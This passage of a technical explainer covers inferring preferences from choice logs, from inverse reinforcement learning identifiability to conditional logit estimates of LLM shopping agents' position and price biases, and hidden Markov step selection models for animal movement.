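Van der Laan and colleagues also generalise the anchor, so that the analyst can fix the average reward of several actions in each state instead of the reward of one. The analyst can, for instance, measure that average in a separate dataset where rewards are visible.

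### Errors in the model of behaviour

These results all assume that the agent follows a softmax exactly. Skalse and Abate ask which departures from an assumed model still lead to a reward that ranks all policies correctly, or at least identifies the best ones.

| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the full ranking | Departures that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over ordinary Bellman values | wrong temperature only | any rule that gives every action some probability and makes the best actions the most likely |
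| Softmax over soft Bellman values | wrong temperature only | no simple description |
| Always takes a best action | none | none |

A wrong temperature is tolerable because it only rescales the rewards, which is the first ambiguity. The tolerance in the right-hand column is much broader, but an ordinary bias can exceed it. Suppose an agent favours whichever tool is listed first. If the bias is weaker than the difference in value between the tools, the better tool is still the more likely choice in either order, and the analyst can identify it. If the bias is stronger, the agent usually picks the worse tool when it is listed first, and the fitted reward is higher for that tool in those cases.

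An analyst who assumes the wrong kind of softmax can make a similar error. The soft Bellman equation gives extra value to having several good options, so an agent that follows it would prefer a path that offers a choice between two foods worth 4.9 each over a path to a single food worth 5. An analyst who uses ordinary Bellman values would conclude that one of the two foods is better than the single one.

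Skalse and Abate also find that slight errors in the assumed γ, or in the assumed consequences of actions, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. These are worst cases, and a typical error may have a smaller effect. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Can behaviour separate a goal from the skill of pursuing it?

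An analyst who doesn't want to assume a softmax might try to infer the agent's decision rule along with its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't determine both. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner could produce the same policy whatever the reward is.

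Three explanations of this kind fit any behaviour. The agent may want nothing and act from fixed habit. It may get a reward of 1 for whatever it does in each state and 0 for anything else, and always choose the action with the highest immediate reward. Or it may get −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and always choose the action with the lowest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner, the rule that turns rewards into actions, also preserves the behaviour. For example, the agent in the mud may like food and choose well, or it may like mud, hate food and choose badly. In the formulas, the agent that hates food has rewards of 1 for mud and −5 for food, with a temperature of −1.

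Observing more environments reduces the shaping ambiguity, but it can't distinguish the reversed agent from the original. Both enter the mud 27 percent of the time when the food is gone, and they behave the same way in every other environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations would not rule out these contrived ones. They measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour are enough to compute the policy, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The three contrived explanations need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. Reversing the signs also takes only a short instruction, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

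They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the contrived ones. For instance, a realistic account of human bias would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The comparison depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The proofs exclude such languages by assuming that the basic operations have short programs.

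Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

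How much the problem matters depends on why the analyst wants the reward. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares the problem with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. A reward and its reversal are also interchangeable if the goal is only to predict the agent, but choosing the wrong one would be disastrous if the goal is to give the agent what it wants.

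The argument also applies only to evidence from behaviour. An analyst of an AI agent may know how developers trained it. If they rewarded it for finding food, training is very unlikely to have produced an agent that hates food and reliably fails to avoid it. This evidence can rule out the reversed explanation, but it doesn't show that the agent's reward matches the training signal in detail.

### Bounds on behaviour in new settings

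Knowing what an agent wants may not be enough to predict its choices, which also depend on how it thinks the world works. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can conclude about how an agent will behave in its next setting when the log records the agent's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original setting, and that the log contains examples of every decision.

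Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the original setting, 40 percent of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. The AI then moves to a setting where a second drug gives every patient that blood pressure. The AI has never seen how the other 60 percent respond at that blood pressure, so its model could predict almost anything for them. One model that fits the log implies success rates of 80 percent for treatment 1 and 20 percent for treatment 0. Another fits equally well and implies 40 percent for treatment 1 and 80 percent for treatment 0.

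The bounds come from assuming the worst about the unseen cases. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of the other 60 percent and treatment 0 works for all of them. Treatment 1's advantage is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one has a worst-case advantage above zero, so here the AI might choose either. With the same success rates, treatment 1 would be the certain choice if more than two-thirds of the original patients had that blood pressure.

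Weaker assumptions lower the bounds, and a bound of −1 carries no information:

| What the observer assumes | Worst-case advantage of treatment 1 | Worst-case advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| the AI's model is exact in the original setting | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| the model's probabilities may be off by a total variation distance of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| the AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recorded successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
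| the AI pursues a proxy with no known link to recorded success | −1 | −1 |
| 90% of the new patients have that blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| blood pressure will change in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues prove that the last row holds for any log. If the AI knows that something about a variable will change, but neither it nor the observer knows how, the observer can't rule out any decision from past behaviour. Someone analysing an agent's log is usually closer to the fourth row, because they don't know the agent's utility and are trying to infer it.

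A step selection function fitted to the same log would still make a definite prediction for the new patients, because its exponential form extends the fitted effects of blood pressure and treatment to combinations that the log doesn't contain. The bounds don't depend on that assumption. Bellot and colleagues show that observing the AI in additional settings, where experimenters have fixed some of the variables that will change, can tighten the bounds. A log in which every patient received the second drug would remove all the uncertainty in this example.

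## What has been estimated from AI agents' choices

The fullest estimates of what attracts AI agents come from artificial shops rather than logs of everyday use, because an analyst who builds the environment can decide what varies in it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store called ACES and tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in it.

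On each trial, the model saw a screenshot of eight products of one kind, such as mousepads or washing machines, in two rows of four. The prompt asked it to buy a good one for someone who gave no particular requirements. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product. In each version, they shuffled the products, assigned "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" tags at random, and randomly changed each product's price, rating and number of reviews from their real values. This gave them between 3,756 and 3,953 usable choice sets per model.

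They fitted a conditional logit with a constant for each product, which absorbs anything about the product that stayed the same from page to page, such as its brand. Buying any product ends the task, so these coefficients don't include the value of later steps, unlike the coefficient for mud.

| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
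| First column (against fourth) | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Second column | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Third column | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| "Only X Remaining" tag | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
| Log of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Log of number of reviews | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

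The standard errors are below 0.1 except for ratings, where they are between 0.2 and 0.3. All three models favoured cheap, well-rated and much-reviewed products and those in the top row, but their column preferences differed. For a product that a model would otherwise buy 10 percent of the time, the "Overall Pick" tag raised the share to 24 percent for Claude, 20 percent for GPT-4.1 and 43 percent for Gemini.

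A coefficient is easier to understand as a trade-off against price. Multiplying a price by λ changes Claude's utility for the product by −1.623 × ln λ, and moving the product to the top row adds 1.224. The two cancel when

λ = exp(1.224/1.623) ≈ 2.1

Being in the top row therefore offsets roughly a doubling of a product's price in Claude's choices. The same calculation gives a price increase of 91 percent for GPT-4.1 and 17 percent for Gemini. These figures depend on the assumed form of the statistical model, because the random changes doubled a product's price in only about one in a hundred draws.

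Newer releases have replaced all three models. Nobody appears to have rerun ACES on their successors, although several studies from late 2026 address similar questions using newer models.

### What randomisation supplies

On a real shopping site, the products at the top are often the best sellers, so a purchase log can't show whether an agent likes the top of the page or the products that usually appear there. Animal tracks have the same weakness. If a park's forest is mostly far from roads, an elk that avoids roads will seem to like forest, and an ecologist can adjust for this only by measuring both forest cover and distance to roads. In ACES, the researchers placed products at random, so no hidden quality of the products could be systematically linked to position. They also knew every product the agent could choose.

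Randomisation doesn't explain why a feature matters. The model had no information that the order was random, and a sensible shopper might favour the top row after learning that good products usually come first. Randomisation also doesn't guarantee that the coefficients will predict choices on a different kind of page. Allouah and colleagues also ran a simpler test, with eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose that listing 71 percent of the time, whereas the coefficients in the table predict about 18 percent. Gemini chose it every time, against a prediction of about 20 percent.

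A likely reason is that the products on the main pages differed in ways the features didn't capture. These differences make choices look more random, which shrinks every coefficient. Listings that are identical apart from their ratings have no such differences. The temperature in a fitted logit therefore depends on the page as well as on the model making the choice.

### Comparing models by ratios

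The temperature divides every coefficient but cancels in their ratios, so an analyst should compare models by ratios. Relative to price, Claude gives ratings more weight than Gemini does. An extra 0.1 stars offsets a price increase of 35 percent for Claude and 28 percent for Gemini. Gemini's coefficient for ratings is higher, at 5.388 against 4.913, but its price coefficient exceeds Claude's by a larger proportion.

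*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models choices among real New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order switched. The coefficient on the log of price ranged from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for a version of Qwen3. Much of that spread reflects how consistently the models chose, so Kireyev divided the coefficient for review scores by the one for price to find what each model would pay for one more point on a ten-point review scale at a nightly rate of $250. These amounts ranged from $68 to $1,071 and had almost no correlation with consistency. They also varied within one family. GPT-5.4 would pay $107, the smaller Mini $222 and the smallest, Nano, $500, so an estimate from the largest model would be far too low for the other two.

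Five of the 28 models picked the first hotel between 88 and 100 percent of the time. Taking ratios doesn't help for these models, because their choices hardly depended on the hotels' features.

Another way to estimate a price is to search for it directly. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave a model two matched products, attached a sales claim such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. This method requires no logit and reveals differences that choice rates hide. For six of the claims, the model chose the product with the claim in at least 95 percent of trials at equal prices, but the price increases that offset those claims ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. Choice rates had the same limitation in the delay experiment with mud and food.

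### Whether position belongs to the objective

If a model pays twice as much for an item in the top row, this could be a preference, which belongs in w, or a habit, which belongs in φ. The fit can't distinguish the two, so the analyst has to test the model under different conditions.

Allouah and colleagues found that a product's position still affected the models' choices when a text list replaced the page. They ran this test to check whether the models simply saw the top of the screenshot better. Being first in the list rather than last multiplied Claude's odds of choosing a product by about 7.5, while Gemini most favoured third place.

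They also told the models not to be influenced by position. The top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039 for Claude, from 1.076 to 0.977 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.659 to 0.420 for Gemini. They describe the change for Claude as not statistically significant, but the standard errors they report imply that it is more than three times its standard error. The instruction probably had a small effect, and Claude would still pay 80 percent more for a product in the top row.

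The models were far more responsive to an instruction about price. Adding a sentence saying that the user was price sensitive moved the price coefficient from −1.762 to −5.644 for Claude and from −1.750 to −9.243 for GPT-4.1. This contrast is decent evidence that position doesn't enter the choice in the way price does, as a consideration the model can weigh more or less heavily on request. It isn't conclusive, since training could also instil a preference that a prompt can't shift.

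Ratios also matter for interpreting the price instruction. With it, the top row still raised GPT-4.1's odds of choosing a product by 85 percent at a given price, but a 7 percent price increase was enough to cancel this advantage, compared with 97 percent under the original prompt. The instruction also cut the coefficient for ratings by about half. The more plausible explanation is that it led the model to consider quality less, but if the analyst treats the choices made without the instruction as the reference policy, it seems to have added a dislike of high ratings.

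During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and the top-row coefficient went from −0.071 to 0.586. The coefficient also rose within the official release, from 0.344 in August 2025 to 0.659 in late September. A stable objective wouldn't reverse like this, but the update also changed which products the model bought, with one fitness watch losing 25 percentage points of market share. Instability alone therefore doesn't show that the position effect is an artefact and the choice of product a real preference.

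Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, a study from November 2026, come closer to an answer by separating two things that usually go together. When a model names its choice by a letter, and the letters run in reading order, the product at the top left is also product A. Kim and colleagues showed newer models, among them Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, images of shelves with 12 products labelled A to L. Each product stood in every position exactly once, and the letters ran in reading order, in reverse or at random. They then fitted

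P(j) ∝ exp(α + γ + δ)

where α depends on the letter, γ on the position and δ on the product.

Both artefacts were large. Depending on the model, a product labelled A had between 2.3 and 8.8 times the odds it would have had with a typical letter. The log-odds of a choice were 0.66 to 1.18 higher for the top shelf than for the bottom one, compared with 0.11 higher for people choosing from photographs of shelves. When the researchers turned the image upside down, Claude and Qwen favoured the original bottom shelf, which was now at the top. When the researchers sent the four shelves as separate images in random order, these two models favoured whichever shelf came first.

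A preference that changes with the order of the input is hard to describe as an aim about products. Misreading doesn't explain the preference, because the models could identify a named or priced product about as well on the bottom shelf as on the top one. When the prompt described a need that only one product met, they chose that product on 90 to 96 percent of shelves, wherever it stood. The order of the input seems to matter most when the model has little else to base its choice on.

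This supports putting letter and position in φ. Kim and colleagues estimate α and γ on some categories and subtract them from choices in others, much as an ecologist removes the movement kernel. They can also estimate both effects from photographs with the products painted over, where there is nothing to prefer. Qwen picked the first letter in 45 percent of these photographs, and the correction reduced this to 14 percent, while an even choice would give 9 percent. The correction improves the product rankings to a limited extent. For Claude, the correlation between the ranking from 12 answers per shelf and the reference ranking rose from 0.44 to 0.54.

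The label effect also qualifies a mathematical result. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model which must answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces, follows a conditional logit exactly, because it computes a score for every token and applies a softmax. An analyst with access to the scores can therefore read off utilities without counting choices. But the scores belong to labels such as "A", so they include any liking for the letter. The softmax also doesn't prevent an option's score from changing when the other options change. The study found that models chose coherently on economic content but were sensitive to an option's position and to which other options were offered, and that models more sensitive to one tended to be more sensitive to the other.

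### Hotel rooms and human prices

Estimates of willingness to pay can be set beside human ones. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, borrowed the design of a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. Seven attributes give 480 possible rooms, which the researchers paired at random into 240 choices. They told Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose for a user who relies on them for every decision, fitted a logit to each model's answers, and divided each coefficient by the one for price. The results, in Hong Kong dollars per night, were:

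| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in mini bar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the view and the floor less than the guests did, and the club and free cancellation much more. Reusens and colleagues use the human values for scale and don't treat them as correct. Some of the gaps may come from the prompt's wording. The prompt explained that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails, and when the researchers removed this, Llama's value for the club fell from 1,874 to 864. A longer description of the view, which mentioned sunsets and famous people's boats, nearly doubled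 Gemini's value for it and more than quadrupled the other two models' values. The researchers think hotels could use this sensitivity to manipulate the models. The models' response is partly reasonable, though, since a room with a better view is worth more.

The individual figures are rough. Switching the order of the two rooms changed Llama's value for the view from $511 to $193 and GPT-4o's from $116 to $365. Rooms cost between $1,600 and $3,200, so the prices in any choice differed by at most $1,600. Llama's values for the club and for cancellation both exceed that difference, so they depend on the assumption that each extra dollar matters equally.

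Ratios can also be unusable. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's estimated value for the club was 92,562 dollars a night, because the price coefficient, the denominator, was close to zero. The figure itself means little, but price had probably almost stopped affecting the choice. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. The likelihood then keeps rising as the price coefficient grows, so the fit has no finite solution.

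Newer models' response to price also depends heavily on the prompt. Kim and colleagues found no clear response to price in any of the three commercial models they tested when the prompt described an ordinary shopper. When it described a budget shopper, the models' price elasticities ranged from −2.3 to −5.6, meaning a 1 percent price rise cut a product's share of choices by 2.3 to 5.6 percent. An estimate of an agent's price sensitivity therefore reflects both the agent and its instructions.

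Newer models also tend to pay more than people for things other than hotel rooms. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates willingness to pay for a one-level improvement in a local watershed at $1,155 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $1,623 for GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with an average of $316 for people in an earlier survey. GPT-4o's estimate was higher than the largest price offered. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices depended too little on price to give an estimate.

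### Recovering a reward that the researchers chose

Nobody can check whether the estimates in these studies are right, because the models' true objectives are unknown. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, avoided this problem by choosing the reward themselves. They used reinforcement learning to make the output of two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. Then they tried to recover the reward with an older form of inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that scores the trained model's outputs above the original model's by a clear margin.

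The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger. When the researchers retrained the original 70-million-parameter model with the recovered reward, 6.2 percent of its output was toxic, compared with 6.7 percent after training with the true reward and 12.4 percent for the original model.

This test is weaker than it seems because the researchers sorted the example sentences into toxic and non-toxic before fitting, which gave the method the dimension it was supposed to discover. An auditor looking for an unknown goal couldn't do this. The accuracy figures also measure agreement with toxicity labels rather than with the true reward. Both recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the true reward did, so they must differ from it. The more accurate one came from the larger model, where training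 had reduced toxic output only from 23.7 to 22.2 percent, so much of the accuracy may have come from the labelled sentences.

The fit was also ambiguous. It produced 60 reward functions for the smaller model, one per pass through the data. Eight of those the researchers examined classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly punished toxicity while others mainly rewarded its absence. Some of this variation comes from the usual freedom to add a constant to a reward or change its scale. Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety as a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits the task, but it is a limitation for someone who wants to know what a model was trained to do. In another run, where the original training had gone badly, the method still returned a reward function for the smaller model, but that function was 50 percent accurate, no better than guessing.

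*IR³* (2026), a later method, is much closer to step selection. It takes one response from the trained model and several from the baseline model for the same prompt, and fits a reward function to distinguish the trained model's response from the others. The baseline probabilities cancel, as φ does when an ecologist draws control points from it, leaving a softmax over the rewards. Whole responses replace locations, and a neural network replaces β. The method doesn't require anyone to sort the responses by toxicity first. According to the paper, many reward functions would still fit the same behaviour.

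### A useless key

A researcher can also assign a goal in the prompt and measure what else influences the agent's choices. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square on a grid it could see in full. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 percent on the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares) to 79 percent on the largest (15 by 15), and from 100 percent on open floor to 67 percent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so this task showed nothing like the preference for the top of the page.

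Some grids contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent always fetched it and reached the goal. When there was no door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. If it would otherwise have split evenly between the routes, a step selection function would give the key a β of ln(0.673/0.327), or about 0.72.

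The key was of no use for the agent's assigned goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games, and didn't fully suppress this association. An analyst who saw only the coefficient could easily report that the agent collects keys for their own sake. A test with a door that sometimes needs the key would show how strongly the agent's attraction to the key depends on its usefulness. It is unknown whether larger and newer models share this attraction.

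The researchers also tested whether the model's mistakes came from a wrong internal picture of the grid. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to infer the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, and it was right about 70 to 75 percent of the time. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe decoded. They conclude that many errors reflect poor beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of commitment to the goal.

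That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison needs a baseline. On open ground, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a mistaken move has a fair chance of being right on some other map. The figure was 88 percent on nearly open grids and only 37 percent in mazes. In a maze, usually only one move is right, and a random error would match a mistaken map up to about a third of the time. The real grid also accounted for more of the agent's moves overall than the decoded one, 87 percent against 82.5 percent. Altering the model's internal activity at a single layer, at the points where the probe had read the map, didn't change the agent's choice of move.

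## When preferences switch with an unobserved mode

The fits described so far use one set of coefficients for a chooser's whole log. Suppose an animal repeatedly chooses between a forest point and an open point. In half its decisions it wants cover and has β = 2 for forest, and in the other half it wants to graze and has β = −2. It takes the forest point 88 percent of the time when it wants cover and 12 percent of the time when it wants to graze, or 50 percent overall. A single β fitted to all its decisions would be 0, the same as for an animal that doesn't care about forest, even though forest matters to this animal in every decision.

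The pooled estimate isn't the average of the true coefficients. If the animal wanted cover in 70 percent of its decisions, it would choose forest 65 percent of the time, and the fitted β would be 0.63, while the average coefficient would be 0.8.

The order of the choices contains information that the totals leave out. If the animal keeps the same mode from one decision to the next with probability 0.9, two successive choices match 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an indifferent animal. If the animal instead picked a mode at random before every decision, successive choices would match half the time, and nobody could tell its log from a series of coin tosses.

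### Fitting modes and preferences together

In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved mode affects what the analyst sees, and the probability of each mode at the next step depends only on the current mode. *A Multi-State Conditional Logistic Regression Model for the Analysis of Animal Movement* put a separate step selection function inside each mode. The combined model has three parts:

- a vector of selection coefficients for each mode, usually with its own movement kernel
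- a transition matrix M, which holds the probability of moving from each mode to each other mode, or of staying
- the probability δ of starting in each mode

The likelihood has to cover every possible sequence of modes. With two modes and 1,000 steps, the number of sequences has 302 digits. The *forward algorithm* avoids listing them by keeping one running total per mode, which is the probability of having made all the choices so far and being in that mode now:

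1. Multiply each mode's starting probability by the probability of the first choice in that mode.
2. Use the transition matrix to carry the totals forward one step.
3. Multiply each total by the probability of the next choice in that mode.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the log, then add up the totals.

In matrix form, the likelihood is δ P₁ M P₂ M … P_T 1, where each diagonal matrix P_t contains the probability of choice t under each mode, and the final 1 is a column of ones, which sums the result over the modes.

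For the animal in the example, a log of forest, forest, open gives these totals:

| Choice | Total for wanting cover | Total for wanting to graze | Probability that it wants cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| forest | 0.440 | 0.060 | 88% |
| forest | 0.354 | 0.012 | 97% |
| open | 0.038 | 0.040 | 49% |

Before the second choice, the total for wanting cover is 0.9 × 0.440 + 0.1 × 0.060 = 0.402, and multiplying by 0.88 gives 0.354. The last row adds up to 0.079, which is the likelihood of the log. The fit estimates the transition probabilities along with the coefficients.

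*Decoding* means working out which mode the animal was in at each step. The one open choice leaves the mode in doubt, but later choices help settle it. The probability that the animal still wanted cover at the third step rises to 80 percent if the fourth choice is forest and falls to 19 percent if it is open. The forward-backward algorithm uses later choices in this way to revise the probabilities throughout the log. The Viterbi algorithm instead finds the single most likely sequence of modes, which is convenient for drawing maps but doesn't show how uncertain the mode was at each step.

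The likelihood can have several peaks, so analysts usually repeat the search from many starting values. *A Multi-State Conditional Logistic Regression Model* fits its model by *expectation-maximization* (EM). EM computes the probability of each mode at each step from the current coefficients, fits a conditional logit for each mode with the steps weighted by those probabilities, and repeats.

The model in *Inference in MCMC step selection models* (2018) lets the scale of movement change with the mode but keeps the same habitat preferences in every mode, so fitting it would not reveal the two preferences in the example.

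### Ignoring the modes, or sorting the steps first

As a shortcut, many ecologists use step lengths and turning angles to sort steps into modes, then fit a separate step selection function to each group. Pohle, Signer and colleagues (2024), in *How to account for behavioral states in step-selection analysis*, compared this two-step method with a fit that ignores modes and with the joint fit described above. They simulated 100 tracks of 1,000 locations in each of three scenarios, with two modes and a 0.9 probability of staying in the same mode from one step to the next. The table below shows the results for 500 control points per step. Cells with two figures give one for each mode.

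| What differs between modes | True β | Significant β, plain fit | Significant β, two-step | Significant β, joint fit | Steps in the wrong mode, two-step | Steps in the wrong mode, joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| movement and preference | 0, 2 | 100% | 39%, 100% | 1%, 100% | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| preference only | −2, 2 | 58% | 57% | 100%, 100% | 49% | 1.9% |
| movement only | 0, 0 | 17% | 4%, 5% | 5%, 6% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

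The middle row is the example from the start of this section. The plain fit gave estimates near zero, and in 42 percent of runs an analyst would have concluded that the animal ignored the feature. In the other 58 percent, the analyst would have concluded that the animal had a single preference for the whole track, which is also wrong. This second error probably arises because the usual standard error treats every step as independent, although each mode lasts for many steps. In the two-option example, this alone would make β look significant in about 41 percent of long logs.

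The two-step method did no better there because both modes had the same movement kernel. It put all the steps in one group and so misclassified about half of them. When the kernels differed, it sorted 94 percent of steps correctly, but the errors still biased its estimates. It overestimated the indifferent mode's coefficient by 0.18, underestimated the other mode's by 0.13, and reported a preference in the indifferent mode in 39 percent of runs, when 5 percent would be expected by chance. The joint fit showed no evident bias in any scenario, though these were favourable tests because the simulated animals followed exactly the model being fitted.

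Pohle and colleagues then analysed 28 bank voles in outdoor enclosures, with positions recorded every six minutes. The features were maps of where each other vole in the enclosure had recently been. For most animals, the joint fit separated a slow mode from a faster one. In the slow mode, 21 of the 28 showed no significant response to any other vole. In the faster mode, most were attracted to at least one vole of the opposite sex. For three voles, an attraction appeared in the joint fit but not in the plain fit, and for one vole, an attraction appeared only in the plain fit.

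The timing of these modes doesn't fit well with rest and activity. Bank voles are known to rest for about three hours and then move about for one, so they should be active for roughly a quarter of the time. In the decoded sequences, the voles spent 63 percent of their time in the faster mode. The two modes may be real patterns of movement that don't correspond to the biological states the researchers had in mind.

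### Modes in zebras, bison and deer

Klappstein, Thomas and Michelot (2023), in *Flexible hidden Markov models for behaviour-dependent habitat selection*, applied a joint fit to 7,246 half-hourly positions of one zebra in Zimbabwe. In the mode they call encamped, it moved 60 metres per step on average and had no consistent direction. In the exploratory mode, it moved 430 metres per step and tended to keep its heading. Its preferences differed as well:

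| Habitat, compared with grassland | β when encamped | β when exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Bushed grassland | 0.21 | −1.00 |
| Bushland | −0.19 | −2.19 |
| Woodland | −0.56 | −1.96 |

The zebra was about nine times as likely to choose grassland as equally accessible bushland when exploring, but only 1.2 times as likely when encamped. The model also lets the probabilities of switching between modes vary with the time of day. The fitted values imply that an encamped zebra had a 26 percent chance of starting to explore in the half hour after 7 a.m., compared with 7 percent in the half hour after 7 p.m. For about 15 percent of steps, neither mode had a probability above 75 percent, so a map that assigns every step to one mode makes the modes look more clearly separated than they are.

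Prima, Duchesne and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-mode movement decisions across widely ranging behavioral processes*, fitted two-mode models to 18 zebras, 42 bison and 15 mule deer. The zebras' coefficient on the log of distance to the nearest waterhole changed sign, from 0.61 when encamped to −1.02 when travelling. Doubling the distance therefore made a place about 1.5 times as attractive to an encamped zebra and half as attractive to a travelling one. Bison favoured roads when travelling (β = 1.17) but showed no clear response to them when encamped. Migrating deer headed for the previous year's summer range much more strongly when travelling than during stops.

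They also applied the two-step method to the bison and found no significant preference for meadows in the encamped mode, where the joint fit gave a coefficient of 0.31. This is weaker evidence against the two-step method than the simulations are, because nobody knows the bison's true coefficients. Part of the disagreement could also come from the choice set, since the researchers drew control points for encamped steps from within 140 metres in the two-step analysis but from within 1.6 kilometres in the joint one.

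### How many modes to fit

In most of these studies, the researchers fixed the number of modes at two before fitting. An analyst can also fit models with different numbers of modes and compare them by AIC or BIC, a similar score with a heavier penalty for each parameter. With 1,000 choices, BIC adds about 7 per parameter, whereas AIC adds 2. In Pohle and colleagues' simulations, BIC picked the right model in at least 98 percent of runs, but none of the candidate models had more than two modes.

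With real data, AIC and BIC both tend to select too many modes, AIC more so. An extra mode can improve the fit by accounting for whatever the others describe badly, such as a few outliers, a curved response to forest cover, or a feature that the analyst left out. One male vole spent 96 percent of its time in one mode, and the other mode seemed to capture its rare long moves. BIC selected a simpler model for 10 of the 28 voles. When Pohle and colleagues fitted two modes to simulated animals that had only one, the estimates for one mode were close to the true values and those for the other were unusable.

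They recommend combining these criteria with expert knowledge and a close look at the fitted modes. An ecologist who finds a third mode in a zebra's track can ask whether zebras do anything that matches it. Without that kind of expertise about AI agents, we could be more confident in a mode from an agent's log if a separate fit to new logs found it again with similar coefficients.

### Switching or lasting differences

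A pooled estimate of 0 can also come from agents that never switch. Suppose five agents always have β = 2 and another five always have β = −2. A *random-effects model* gives each agent its own coefficient, drawn from a bell curve, and estimates the centre and width of that curve. Here the estimated mean would be 0 and the standard deviation about 2, which at least shows that the agents' preferences differ. The model also pulls each agent's estimate towards the mean, most strongly when that agent's log is short.

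Switching can easily look like lasting differences of this kind. If ten identical agents all switch between coefficients of 2 and −2 with a probability of 0.1 per step, about two-thirds of five-step logs will contain no switch, and each of these will seem to come from an agent with fixed preferences. Longer logs reduce the problem but don't remove it. After 200 choices, the agents' estimated coefficients would still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.34, while the usual standard error would be 0.14. A random-effects model that treats choices as independent would attribute the excess variation to differences between the agents, even though they are identical.

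An analyst makes the opposite mistake by fitting one hidden Markov model to the pooled logs of agents that never switch. The fit returns the coefficients 2 and −2, and decoding puts each agent in a single mode for its whole log. Transition probabilities close to zero are a warning sign, but modes that last for hundreds of steps also produce them when the logs are short.

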